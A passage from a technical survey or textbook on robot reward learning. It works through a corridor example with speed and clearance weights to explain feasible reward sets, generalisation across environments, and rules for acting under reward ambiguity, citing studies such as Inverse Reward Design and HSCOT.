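Jeon and colleagues had no human teacher in the case study. They chose the true weights themselves and worked out feedback that a person with those preferences could give, so the feedback contains no mistakes. They give no rule for how the robot chose the trajectories it showed. The case study covers only one true reward and one sequence of feedback, with no alternative such as three comparisons in a row. A reviewer of their conference submission called it a "hypothetical case study". It shows how different kinds of feedback can narrow the same set of possible rewards, but not how often they would succeed.

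Real corrections can also change features the person did not mean to change. Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted a cup closer to the table but tended to pull it towards their own body as well. A robot that learned from every changed feature wrongly concluded that it should move closer to the person, who then had to correct it again. Unlike this simulated person, the person in Jeon and colleagues' task cares about that distance, so the same slip could make a trajectory worse overall and produce a false inequality, which later feedback could not undo.

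One way to avoid accidental changes is to leave the arm's motion alone and move the objects around it. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, tried this with a robot that had to avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. None of their models learned that only the laptop mattered when the researchers corrected the robot's motion, but one learned nearly the right feature when they moved the laptop instead. The researchers made all the corrections themselves and have not yet run a study with users.

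This method would help less in the case study because the robot already knows the features and their signs. Moving the person away from a fixed path would change only H, so it would rule out no reward functions, just as a correction in the corridor rules out none if it changes only clearance.

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) ran the kind of test the case study lacks. Fifteen people taught a real robot arm with seven joints, five on each of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping away from the person, and scooping and pouring. Each person gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. The robot learned the reward as a neural network instead of as weights on known features. Their method had lower regret than all three rival methods in the keep-away task, and significantly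 lower regret than two of them in the other tasks.

The rival methods received different feedback, such as six demonstrations, so this result does not isolate the benefit of mixing kinds of feedback. A simulation in the same paper comes closer to isolating it. With six pieces of feedback in total, Mehta and Losey's method had lower regret with all three kinds than with only one or two.

They also tested how much it helps to know the features, this time with simulated people and a real arm. After 20 pieces of feedback, methods that learned weights on the features matched or beat the neural network when the robot had all the relevant features, but the neural network did better when one or more were missing. Jeon and colleagues' arm always has the right three features, so their case study tests only the easier situation.

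## Why rewards that agree in one environment can disagree in another

In Jeon and colleagues' robot-arm study, many weight vectors produced the same motion in both training environments, but some of them brought the hand too close to the person in a test environment. This happened even though the designer had not made a mistake. Feedback constrains a reward only through feature differences between the trajectories people choose from, and trajectories in a new environment can differ in ways that no earlier feedback covered.

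The corridor robot can run into the same problem. After the person demonstrates B, the feasible set runs from 32.5 to 63.4 degrees, and B is the best trajectory at every angle in it. Suppose the robot then enters a test room where the person stands somewhere else, and only two trajectories are possible.

| Trajectory | Speed | Clearance | True score (t = 45°) | Angles at which it scores highest |
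|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 5 | 1 | 4.24 | 0° to 56.3° |
| G | 2 | 3 | 3.54 | 56.3° to 90° |

F and G tie when 5 cos t + sin t = 2 cos t + 3 sin t, which gives tan t = 1.5. A robot that uses any reward with t between 56.3 and 63.4 degrees will choose G, although the person prefers F. These rewards make up 23% of the feasible set. Each has a regret of 0.71 in the test room but zero in the corridor.

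### Behavioural equivalence classes

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the set of rewards that make a policy optimal its *behavioural equivalence class*. For a linear reward, they write it as the weights that satisfy

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

for every state s, every action a that is optimal there, and every alternative b. Here μ(s, a) lists the total features the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy, with later features counting for less. This is Ng and Russell's condition from 2000, rewritten in terms of features.

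Each class of rewards is defined for a policy in a particular environment. In the corridor, the class for choosing B runs from 32.5 to 63.4 degrees. In the test room, the class for choosing F runs from 0 to 56.3 degrees. A reward leads to the right choice in both environments only if it lies in both classes, between 32.5 and 56.3 degrees.

Brown and Niekum state that a robot loses nothing by acting on a reward from the class, as long as the reward isn't the same in every state. This is true only in the environment for which they computed the class, and only if the robot breaks ties correctly.

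One example is a grid of six cells, some white and one grey, with the goal in the upper left. The full optimal policy shows that both colours have a negative reward and that grey is bad enough to justify a detour from the top right cell. A single demonstration from the top right cell shows as much as the whole policy, but one from a different cell does not rule out that grey is no worse than white. So even within one environment, what people can teach depends on where the robot starts.

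### When unlimited feedback is not enough

Larian and colleagues extend the behavioural equivalence class to any mixture of feedback from any number of environments, which makes it the same as the feasible set used here. They prove that even unlimited, error-free feedback from one environment can fail to rule out rewards that feedback from another environment would rule out.

The theorem applies to two environments with the same features and the same true reward. It requires the second environment to have a feature difference that no combination of the first environment's differences can produce, even with negative multipliers.

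For example, suppose the person also cares how far the robot stays from a glass vase. The true weights on speed, clearance and distance from the vase are (1, 1, 1), ignoring the scale. There is no vase in the corridor, so all four trajectories have the same value for the third feature. A hall with a vase has two routes, J with features (4, 2, 0) and K with features (3, 2, 2). The person prefers K, which scores 7, to J, which scores 6.

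The proof builds a wrong reward that fits everything the robot could learn in the corridor:

1. Take a feature difference from the hall that the corridor cannot produce. Here K minus J is (−1, 0, 2).
2. Remove the part that combinations of corridor differences can produce, which is (−1, 0, 0). The remainder, u = (0, 0, 2), is at right angles to every feature difference in the corridor.
3. Add any multiple of u to the true weights, or subtract it. Because u is at right angles to the corridor's differences, no score difference in the corridor changes. The new weights therefore satisfy every inequality that feedback there could provide.
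4. Find an inequality in the hall that does depend on u. There must be one, since the difference in step 1 has a part along u. Here the inequality is that K must score at least as high as J.
5. Move the weights along u, in the direction that makes this inequality harder to satisfy, until it fails. K's true lead is 1, and subtracting u once reduces the lead by 4, so subtracting any multiple above a quarter is enough. Subtracting 0.3u gives the weights (1, 1, 0.4), under which J scores 6 and K scores 5.8.

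A robot with these weights would rank every pair of trajectories in the corridor as the person does, but would pass too close to the vase in the hall. More feedback in the corridor would not help, because the weight on the vase never affects a choice there. Prior knowledge would sometimes help. The proof allows weights of either sign, so if every wrong reward that fits the feedback has a negative weight, knowing that the weight is positive would rule them out.

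### Too few inequalities

The robot makes its mistake in the test room because one demonstration gives only a few inequalities. The theorem does not explain the mistake, because the differences between the corridor's trajectories can be combined to produce any other difference in speed and clearance.

Earlier feedback settles a new choice exactly when the new feature difference is a sum of the earlier ones, each multiplied by a nonnegative number. This is Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. The demonstration of B gives the differences B − D = (−0.7, 1.1) and B − C = (2, −1). To get F − G = (3, −2) from these, the robot would have to multiply B − D by −0.67, so the demonstration does not settle the choice between F and G.

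Now suppose the person also compares D with C and prefers D. Then

F − G = 0.6 (B − D) + 1.27 (D − C)

and both multipliers are positive, so F must score higher than G. In terms of angles, the comparison lowers the top of the range to 52.1 degrees, safely below 56.3.

In the corridor, this comparison would have looked pointless, because the robot chooses B even under the rewards between 52.1 and 63.4 degrees, all of which wrongly rank C above D. The theorem likewise guarantees only that some reward puts two trajectories in the wrong order in the second environment. If neither is the best one there, the robot may still choose correctly. If the hall had a third route with features (5, 3, 1), the robot would choose it under both the true and the wrong weights, so ranking J and K in the wrong order would not affect its choice.

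Some environments reveal much more about the reward than others. Larian and colleagues generated 200 random two-by-three grids, each with cells of two colours, and worked out the feasible set from all the optimal demonstrations in each grid. Some grids left only a thin wedge of weights, while others left a much larger region, typically those with more grey cells, where the features did less to distinguish the optimal routes. They also compared two grids in which every reward that fits the first also fits the second, but not the reverse. Teaching the robot only in the first grid would therefore prepare it for both, but teaching it only in the second would not.

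### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

A reward is *partially identifiable* if several reward functions would produce exactly the same data, however much of it the robot collects. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask when this matters. They treat the data source as a function f of the reward and the intended use as another function g. The ambiguity is harmless if

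f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for all rewards R₁ and R₂. Let f be the best trajectory in the corridor and g the best trajectory in the test room. Rewards at 40 and 60 degrees both give B for f, but they give F and G for g, so the corridor demonstration is not enough for this use. It would be enough if the robot never left the corridor.

Some ambiguity about the reward is harmless in every environment. *Potential shaping* gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which later rewards count for less. Over a whole run, the potential added on entering a state is cancelled on leaving it, so the total changes only by −Φ(start). All runs from the same start shift by the same amount and keep their order. Shaping therefore preserves the optimal policies in every environment, as Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999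 and Skalse and colleagues note. Comparing runs from different starts could reveal the potentials, but the robot doesn't need them to act well.

This guarantee requires a reward that can depend on the next state. Suppose the reward depends only on the current state and action, and a learned reward gives the robot 1 extra for turning left at a junction and 1 less for leaving the room on the left. With no discounting, these changes cancel in a building where every left turn leads to that room. If a left turn leads somewhere else, the robot keeps the extra 1 and may turn left when it shouldn't.

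Two different rewards can also have the same average in one environment but not in another. Suppose a door that a robot pushes closes quietly half the time and slams half the time. A reward of 1 for either result has the same average as a reward of 2 for quiet and 0 for a slam, so the best policy is the same under both. In a building where doors slam nine times out of ten, the averages are 1 and 0.2, and the robot might need a different route. Skalse and colleagues call a change that preserves the average *S′-redistribution*, and define it relative to fixed transition probabilities. We could distinguish the two rewards by asking a person to compare a run with a slam to one without, but not from demonstrations of the best policy.

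### Choosing where to teach

If one environment cannot settle the reward, people have to teach in several, and some will be more useful than others. Larian and colleagues developed a method called *hierarchical set cover optimal teaching*, or HSCOT, which chooses both the environments and the feedback:

1. List every distinct inequality that feedback in the training environments could provide.
2. Add the environment that contributes the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until the chosen environments cover the whole list.
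3. Within those environments, choose individual pieces of feedback in the same way.

The researchers tested it in two sets of 50 simulated grids. The grids in each set shared one true reward but had different layouts. In the second set, the reward depended on the distance to the goal, touching lava, being next to lava, and the number of steps. They held out ten grids from each set for testing and repeated the whole experiment ten times. After teaching, the learner used a maximum-margin method to choose a single reward.

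With HSCOT, the learned reward had zero regret on the held-out grids in the first set, whichever kind of feedback the teacher gave, and nearly zero in the lava grids. Regret was higher in both sets when the teacher chose the same amount of feedback at random. HSCOT covered every inequality on the list, while random teaching covered only a small fraction. In a detailed map of the lava grids, however, emergency stops left a mean regret of 0.188 across all 50, while the other kinds of feedback left none.

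The experiment does not isolate the benefit of choosing environments, because the random teacher chose both the environments and the feedback within them at random. With demonstrations, HSCOT used 4.3 environments on average in the first set and random teaching used 5.2. In the lava grids the numbers were 5.5 and 7.1. These differences seem too small to explain the large gap in coverage, so much of the advantage may have come from choosing better feedback. The teacher also has to know the true reward to tell which inequalities are correct, so a robot that is still learning the reward couldn't use the method itself.

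*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose, in each round, which of the available environments an expert demonstrates in. The learner first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment where a demonstration should reveal most about the directions in the weight space that are still uncertain.

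Their expert usually takes better actions but sometimes worse ones, and the learner knows how random the expert is. Demonstrations from such an expert provide more information than an inequality. If the expert demonstrated many times in the corridor, the robot could work out how much better B is than D from how often the expert made each choice. It could then find the exact angle, but it would still learn nothing about the vase.

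Villin and colleagues prove a two-part bound on regret in a new environment. The first part shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second depends on how much the best behaviour in the new environment relies on directions that no training environment reveals. Reducing this second part, which includes the vase example, requires a different set of training environments, not more demonstrations in the same ones.

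In one experiment, the learner saw 100 demonstrations in ten randomly generated environments, and the researchers measured its worst regret over 1,000 new ones. When some training environments were much more alike than others, the worst regret was 0.126 for a learner that chose its environments from the start, 0.136 for one that cycled through them before choosing, 0.196 for one that only cycled, and 0.244 for one that stayed in a single environment. When all ten were about equally different, choosing instead of cycling lowered the worst regret only from 0.032 to 0.029.

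In another experiment, with 100 mazes, the learner that chose mazes from the start needed only 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100. It often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that no reachable cell was better than any other. The bound requires an initial period of cycling, but both experiments suggest that the learner does not need one.

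### Designing and imagining environments

People who write rewards by hand can also write a separate reward for each environment. The robot can then treat every reward as evidence about a common true reward, as in the method that Ratner and colleagues proposed in 2018.

For example, a designer might write a reward at 60 degrees for the corridor, where it leads to B, and one at 20 degrees for the test room, where it leads to F. Neither reward works in the other room, because 60 degrees leads to G in the test room and 20 degrees leads to D in the corridor. But together the two choices imply that the true angle lies between 32.5 and 56.3 degrees, and every reward in that range works in both rooms. Ratner and colleagues used probabilities instead of hard constraints, and their robot planned with the average reward.

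Across the two main studies, one with grids and the other with the robot arm, the method reduced time by an average of 51.4% and regret by an average of 69.8%. It worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five possible features. When all five were present, designers had to balance them all at once with or without the method, and the advantage disappeared. The researchers showed participants the trajectory their reward should produce, so participants did not have to decide what good behaviour was.

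A robot can also ask about environments that do not exist. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) presents CRED, a method that chooses an imaginary environment and a comparison to make in it. Similarly, the corridor robot could describe the test room without entering it and ask whether the person would prefer F or G. The answer F would lower the top of the robot's range to 56.3 degrees.

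CRED keeps a probability distribution over the weights. It draws several very different weight vectors and plans the best trajectory for each, then finds the pair of trajectories whose comparison should be most informative. An outer search repeats this in different imaginary environments and keeps the most informative environment.

Tung and colleagues tested CRED with ten simulated people on two delivery tasks. In one, a robot crossed grids of brick, gravel, sand and grass. In the other, it learned on a toy network of 12 streets and then planned routes on real street maps, where distances and travel times could be much longer. The table shows the average loss of true reward in the test environments, as a percentage of the true reward earned by the policy optimized for it.

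| How the robot chose its questions | Grids | Street maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories from random behaviour | 4.43% | 0.33% |
| Trajectories from its average reward | 6.32% | 0.62% |
| The same, with imaginary environments | 4.77% | 3.49% |
| Trajectories from diverse rewards | 4.54% | 1.72% |
| The same, with imaginary environments (CRED) | 0.70% | 0.01% |

Imagining environments helped a lot only in combination with trajectories from diverse rewards. A new environment provides little information if both trajectories in it come from nearly the same reward. On the street maps, imagining environments worsened the performance of the robot that used its average reward. CRED's advantage was statistically significant only in the grids. A real person might also find it hard to judge a trade-off in a place they have never seen.

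### When teachers neglect distance from people

Feedback can barely constrain the weight on distance even when a person is present. In the robot-arm study, the distance feature hardly changes once the hand is more than two units away from the person. If the person stands far away during training, most trajectories have nearly the same value for this feature, so which one is best depends on the other features. The weight starts to matter when the person moves closer.

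Teachers can cause a similar problem when they demonstrate a task with several aims and attend to some more than others, a case Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee might keep the cup well away from a laptop but forget about the person at the table. The demonstrations then give misleading evidence about how much distance from the person matters.

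With hard constraints, the robot would permanently exclude the true reward if a teacher in the corridor thought only about speed and demonstrated A. Merker and colleagues use a Bayesian method, which can discard part of what the demonstrations seemed to show.

The robot first sorts the features into well-taught, neglected and irrelevant ones. An earlier method finds the neglected features from how much they vary across the demonstrations, and a language model identifies those that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then changes its probability distribution over the weights, keeping what it learned about the well-taught features, treating all values as equally plausible for the neglected ones, and pushing the weights of the irrelevant ones towards zero. When it then chooses comparisons by information gain, it mostly asks about the neglected features, because their weights are now uncertain.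 It can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to concentrate on it.

The researchers simulated a robot arm with seven joints carrying either a coffee cup or a kitchen utensil near a person. In each of 20 cases, the simulated teacher neglected one or two of four relevant features in ten demonstrations. The robot's score was the true reward of the test trajectories it ranked highest. It scored 13.0% higher with the corrected distribution than with the standard method after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in a case where the teacher had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

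In these simulations, when the teacher had neglected only one feature and the robot asked them to concentrate on it, the scores rose at first and then fell as the robot asked more questions. The answers depended only on that feature, so they gave no information about how to balance it against the others.

Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee task. Each person worked with both the standard and the corrected distribution, with and without the request to focus on a feature. They answered ten questions for each of two tasks. The demonstrations had neglected the laptop in one task and the person in the other. The corrected distribution and the request each significantly improved the learned reward, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. The request also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the average workload from about 25 to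 17 out of 100, but participants did not significantly prefer it, and some would rather have balanced the aims themselves.

The study leaves out the hardest part of the problem. The flawed demonstrations came from a simulation rather than from the participants, and the robot was told exactly which feature was neglected. The researchers also told participants to stay away from the person. In the other simulations, where the robot had to identify the neglected features itself, it sometimes mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one and discarded useful information.

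Merker and colleagues also had a real robot arm carry a knife through a kitchen with a cat on the counter (a box stood in for the cat in the simulated model). When the simulated demonstrations had ignored the cat, the knife still passed much closer to it after ten questions with the standard method than with the corrected method. All these tests used new trajectories in the same scenes, so they do not show how the robot would behave if the person or the cat were somewhere else.

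### Why close weights are not enough

Researchers often judge a learned reward by how close its weights are to the true ones. A common measure is *alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors, which is 1 for a perfect match. In the test room, a reward with higher alignment can lead to more regret. An estimate of 57 degrees is 12 degrees off and has an alignment of 0.98, but it leads to G and a regret of 0.71. There is no regret with an estimate of 10 degrees, which leads to F, even though it is 35 degrees off and has an alignment of 0.82.

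Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, prove that the loss of reward can be unlimited at any alignment below 1, however close. This is because they put no limit on the size of the features. If F and G had features ten times as large, they would still tie at 56.3 degrees, but choosing G would lose 7.1 in reward.

Close weights do give a guarantee when the features are limited. Let φ* be the features of the truly best trajectory and φ̂ those of the trajectory the robot chooses. The regret is w* · (φ* − φ̂). The robot's own weights w score its choice at least as high, so w · (φ* − φ̂) is zero or negative, and subtracting it cannot make the total smaller. Therefore

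regret ≤ (w* − w) · (φ* − φ̂) ≤ ‖w* − w‖ ‖φ* − φ̂‖

For the estimate of 57 degrees in the test room, the weights differ by 0.209 and the features by 3.61, so the regret is at most 0.75. The actual regret is nearly that much, at 0.71. Similar weights are therefore most reassuring when there is a known limit on how much the features of the robot's options can differ.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that a reward can do well in one environment and arbitrarily badly in another, so good performance in training is not a safe measure either. They then tested both alignment and training performance as measures in three tasks: planning a car-like robot's path, simulated driving, and serving drinks with a robot arm. They drew 100 random weight vectors at a time and treated each as an estimate of another. The average correlation between alignment and the reward earned was only 0.41 to 0.45. The correlation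 between the rewards earned in training and in testing was 0.44 for path planning and 0.48 for driving, but 0.80 for serving drinks. A learning algorithm would not produce random weights, so the correlations could be different for learned rewards.

The volume of the feasible set can also be a misleading measure of how much ambiguity remains. Brown and Niekum discuss an earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes that chooses demonstrations to shrink this volume. If two actions are equally good in some state and the teacher demonstrates both, the inequalities combine into an equation. The remaining rewards then lie on a flat surface with no volume, so the method stops, although there may still be infinitely many of them and they may lead to different behaviour.

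Measuring regret in several new environments avoids these problems, but the result depends on which environments the researchers choose. Wilde and Alonso-Mora found driving scenes in which almost any weights earned close to the best reward for most simulated users, so those scenes could hardly expose a bad estimate. They suggest searching for test environments where the learned reward might fail. For a robot that has seen only the demonstration of B, the search should look for rooms where the best options tie at an angle between 32.5 and 63.4 degrees. In a room whose only two options tie at 80 degrees, every reward in the feasible set would lead to the right choice, so the test could not show which of them are wrong.

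## Acting on a set of rewards instead of a single estimate

After the person demonstrates B, the corridor robot still can't tell whether F or G is better in the test room. F, the faster trajectory, scores higher when t is below 56.3 degrees, and G scores higher above that, but the feasible set runs from 32.5 to 63.4 degrees. The robot needs a rule for choosing one action based on the whole set. The available rules lead to different choices, and each adds an assumption that didn't come from the person's feedback.

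### Picking one reward

The simplest rule is to pick any reward in the feasible set and act on it. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls this a "best-case" method because it works well if the chosen reward happens to be the expert's own. The paper cites earlier experiments in which such methods often failed in new settings. A robot that picked an angle at random from the corridor's feasible set would choose G in the test room 23% of the time.

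*Maximum likelihood* picks the reward that makes the observed feedback most probable. It requires a model of how people make mistakes, such as the Boltzmann formula, and the result depends on that model. With β at 1, a demonstration of B is most probable when t is about 53 degrees, which leads to F. With β at 0.1, the estimate rises to 71.5 degrees, which leads to G. That estimate is outside the feasible set, so the robot would choose C in the corridor where the person demonstrated B. When β is this low, all four trajectories are almost equally likely whatever the weights, and the likelihood is highest when B's score is far above the average of the four. This favors a high weight on clearance, because B has much more clearance than the average trajectory but hardly any more speed.

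*Maximum margin* needs no model of mistakes. It picks the weights under which B beats the runner-up by the most. In the corridor, these weights are at 52.1 degrees, where C and D tie for second place, 0.44 behind B. (The maximum likelihood estimate approaches the same angle as β grows.) The rule assumes that the person's choice was clearly better than the alternatives, although under the true reward D is only 0.28 behind. The result also depends on how much the alternatives differ from B. If D had differed from B by half as much, with a speed of 3.35 and a clearance of 1.45, the feasible set would be the same, but the maximum margin weights would move to 56.6 degrees and the robot would choose G.

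The midpoint of the set, 48 degrees, doesn't have this problem, because it leads to F whether D is near B or far from it. But the midpoint depends on how we write the weights. If we describe each reward by the ratio of its clearance weight to its speed weight, the same set runs from 0.64 to 2, and its midpoint is 1.32, or 52.8 degrees. Both midpoints lead to F here, but they would lead to different choices in a room whose two options tied at 50 degrees.

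### Averaging over the set

A Bayesian robot gives each reward a probability and chooses the trajectory with the highest average score. If every angle in the feasible set is equally likely, F averages 4.04 and G averages 3.52, so the robot chooses F. It doesn't have to score the trajectories under every reward, because for linear rewards

average of w · φ(ξ) = (average of w) · φ(ξ)

The average weights point at 48 degrees, so here the average and the midpoint lead to the same choice. Lazzati and Metelli prove more generally that the policy with the lowest average regret is the best policy for the set's average reward, or *centroid*. This is because the robot's choice affects the reward it earns but not the best possible reward, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising average reward.

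Because of this, averaging takes little computation, but *Inverse Reward Design* points out that a robot that plans with the average ignores its uncertainty. The corridor robot would act the same way if it were certain that t was 48 degrees.

The average also requires a prior, which the constraints do not provide. Even a flat prior is an assumption, because a prior that is flat in one parameterization is uneven in another. For the same feasible set, the probability that G is better is 23% if all angles are equally likely, 37% if all ratios of clearance weight to speed weight are equally likely, and 16% if all ratios of speed weight to clearance weight are equally likely.

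A Bayesian robot may also assign probability to rewards outside the feasible set. With β at 1 and a flat prior on all angles from 0 to 90 degrees, the demonstration of B leaves only about 41% of the probability inside the set. The average angle is still about 48 degrees.

Lazzati and Metelli found another bias in flat priors. Before any feedback, a flat prior on the corridor's angles gives B a 34% chance of being the best trajectory and D only 16%, because B is best over a wider range of angles. The prior therefore includes a prediction about what the expert will do. They replace the flat prior with one that gives every deterministic policy the same chance of being best, which in the corridor would be a quarter for each trajectory. These chances are equal in the environment where the expert performed, but not necessarily in a new one.

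With their prior, the centroid has a simple formula. For an expert who always acts optimally, it gives a reward of 1 to the expert's action in each state the expert visits and 0 to every other action there. The robot can work out the centroid from demonstrations alone. If the expert visits 20 states, each in at least one run in ten, then by their theorem 60 sufficiently long runs are enough to find the centroid exactly with 95% probability.

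In one of Lazzati and Metelli's tests of the method on small grids, the expert moved right for a few steps and stopped. The robot then had to act in a grid where the movement actions worked in reverse. It planned with the centroid and tried to repeat the expert's actions in the same places. This may be the best default when nothing else is known, but it is close to the copying that Abbeel and Ng wanted to avoid. The method uses a separate reward for each state and action, so the robot can't use a preference shown in one place to infer anything about another. In the corridor, speed and clearance link one place to another.

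### Preparing for the worst case

A robot can also judge each trajectory by the worst result it could have. One version of this rule maximises the *worst-case reward*. F's lowest score is 3.13, at 63.4 degrees, and G's is 3.30, at 32.5 degrees. The robot therefore chooses G and gives up 0.71 in true reward.

The rule goes wrong because it compares F under one reward with G under another, although the two rewards can't both be true. G is better by only 0.45 at 63.4 degrees, where F does worst, while F is better by 1.46 at 32.5 degrees, where G does worst. A robot that minimises *worst-case regret* compares these two losses and chooses F, because the loss from choosing F is smaller.

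Worst-case regret, like any measure of regret, and average reward both depend on fixing the length of the weights. Lazzati and Metelli add that the set of rewards must be bounded, since otherwise every policy could have infinite regret. They also warn that the rule can be too cautious and that the best policy under it is generally hard to compute.

Choosing at random can reduce worst-case regret further. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows this for choosing treatments when the data do not show which one is better. In the test room, a robot that chose F 77% of the time would have a worst-case average regret of 0.34 instead of 0.45. But under the true reward it would lose 0.17 on average, while a robot that always chose F would lose nothing.

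| Rule | What the robot compares | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, β = 1 | Scores at about 53° | F |
| Maximum likelihood, β = 0.1 | Scores at 71.5° | G |
| Maximum margin | Scores at 52.1° | F |
| Midpoint | Scores at 48° | F |
| Average reward, flat prior on angles | F 4.04, G 3.52 | F |
| Worst-case reward | F 3.13, G 3.30 | G |
| Worst-case regret | F 0.45, G 1.46 | F |

F is the right choice here, but we can't tell from one room which rule is best. If the true angle were 60 degrees, the same demonstration would leave the same feasible set, and the rules that led to G would have given the right choice.

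### Inverse reward design and unforeseen terrain

The best-known early use of the worst-case reward dealt with a different problem, in which a designer overlooks something. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) describes a designer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer never thinks of lava, so the reward doesn't account for it. A robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

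The researchers assumed that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. The training map had no lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot therefore remains uncertain about that weight, even though the designer's reward gives it a specific value.

To act on this uncertainty, the robot draws a sample of weight vectors that are plausible given the designer's reward. It then chooses the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward:

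choose ξ to maximise the minimum over w of w · φ(ξ)

A more cautious version, which finds the worst weights separately at each step of the trajectory, worked much better in the experiments. The researchers suggest that it makes better use of a small sample. A single weight vector that represents the worst case for a whole trajectory must be bad for every type of terrain at once, while one chosen for a single step only has to be bad for the terrain there.

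They tested the planner on grids that were 5% lava and measured how often the robot touched it. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for each type of terrain, and the cautious planner reliably avoided the lava. The planner also helped when two sensors that had agreed in training gave different readings for lava, one matching the target and the other matching grass. The robot went to a target that both sensors detected.

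In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 numbers describing each cell. The cautious planner still avoided lava well if the designer had fitted a reward directly to those numbers. It did worse if the designer had first trained a classifier to recognise dirt, grass and the target, because the classifier had to label lava as one of these three and sometimes labelled it as the target.

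The mistake with F and G happens because the worst-case rule depends on which trajectory counts as zero. Adding the same amount to the features of every trajectory doesn't change which one is best under any given reward, but it can change which has the best worst case. The researchers tried several reference points, and the average features of the robot's behaviour in training worked best in their tests.

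For the corridor robot, this reference would be B. Measured against B, F has a worst case of 0 and G has a worst case of −0.31, so the robot now correctly chooses F. F can't fall below B because the difference between F and B equals the difference between B and C, and we know from the demonstration that B is at least as good as C. If the robot used G as the reference instead, G would have a worst case of 0 and F would have a worst case of −0.45, so the robot would choose G.

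The researchers acknowledge that a cautious robot also avoids good surprises. A robot that has never seen a pot of gold will stay away from it, just as it does from lava. They suggest that the robot should ask the designer about such cases.

Minimising worst-case regret would not solve this problem. Suppose a shortcut across unknown terrain saves 0.2, and the terrain could be worth anything from −1 to 1. The robot's regret could reach 0.8 if it crosses and 1.2 if it goes round. A robot that minimises worst-case regret therefore crosses, as does one that maximises average reward under a flat prior. A robot that maximises worst-case reward goes round. The regret-minimising robot would also go round if it knew that unknown terrain is never better than ordinary ground, but it would have to get that knowledge from a source other than the feedback. Its regret for going round would then be at most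 0.2.

### Learning from demonstrators who fall short

So far, the feasible set has come from a person who demonstrated the best trajectory. Kim and colleagues' method for imperfect demonstrators uses the most that each may fall short, ε, as slack in the constraint:

r(ξ_D) ≥ r(ξ) − ε for every ξ

Suppose someone in the corridor demonstrates D, which falls short of optimal by at most 0.3. A robot that treated D as optimal would rule out the true reward, but a robot that allows for the shortfall keeps every t from 0 to 45.8 degrees, a range that includes the true reward. A second person demonstrates C, which falls short by at most 0.75, so t must be at least 43.8 degrees. Together, the demonstrations leave a range of two degrees. B is the best trajectory throughout that range, although neither person demonstrated it.

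Kim and colleagues prove that imperfect demonstrators can narrow the set in this way even if none of them is close to optimal, but the limits on how far each person falls short have to be fairly tight. If the robot knew only that each person fell short by at most 1, the range would be 36.9 to 69.1 degrees. A limit that is too tight is worse, because it can exclude the true reward. If the limit for D were 0.2, for example, the robot would wrongly conclude that t is at most 41.3 degrees. These limits are often unknown in practice, so Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking how well the learned reward performs.

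Lazzati and colleagues' definition of the feasible set also allows a lower limit on the shortfall, which can split the set into separate pieces. If the robot knows that D falls short by between 0.2 and 0.3, the possible angles are 0 to 6.3 degrees and 41.3 to 45.8 degrees. With a flat prior on these angles, the average weights point to about 20 degrees, which is in neither range. D is the best trajectory at that angle, so the robot would repeat D even though the lower limit implies that a better trajectory exists.

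Kim and colleagues also prove that two common estimates can stay wrong when the constraints would give nearly the right answer. One is a maximum likelihood estimate based on a model like the Boltzmann formula, with a separate β for each demonstrator. In their example, one good demonstrator almost always takes the better of two actions, and many bad ones always take the worse. The bad demonstrators' limits are so loose that they rule out no rewards, while the good demonstrator's limit rules out any reward that rates the worse action more than slightly above the better one. But the likelihood counts every demonstration, so enough bad demonstrators will outweigh the good one. If β is 10 for the good demonstrator and 1 for the bad ones, 27 bad demonstrators are enough to put the worse action ahead by at least 0.5 in the estimate, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference.

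The other is an estimate from rankings. There are three actions, and their rewards must add up to 1. Two mediocre demonstrators, who nearly always take the second-best action, and one perfect demonstrator are each ranked above a bad one, but the perfect demonstrator is never compared with the mediocre ones. The most likely reward then gives everything to the second-best action, because that action wins more comparisons. The constraints avoid this mistake, but they use information missing from the rankings, namely that the perfect demonstrator has a shortfall of zero.

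The experiments gave similar results. Kim and colleagues used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, some of them shortcuts. They measured how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short under the learned reward, so lower is better.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knows one more portal | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum likelihood | 0.594 | 0.330 |
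| Each one knows a different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum likelihood | 0.564 | 0.550 |

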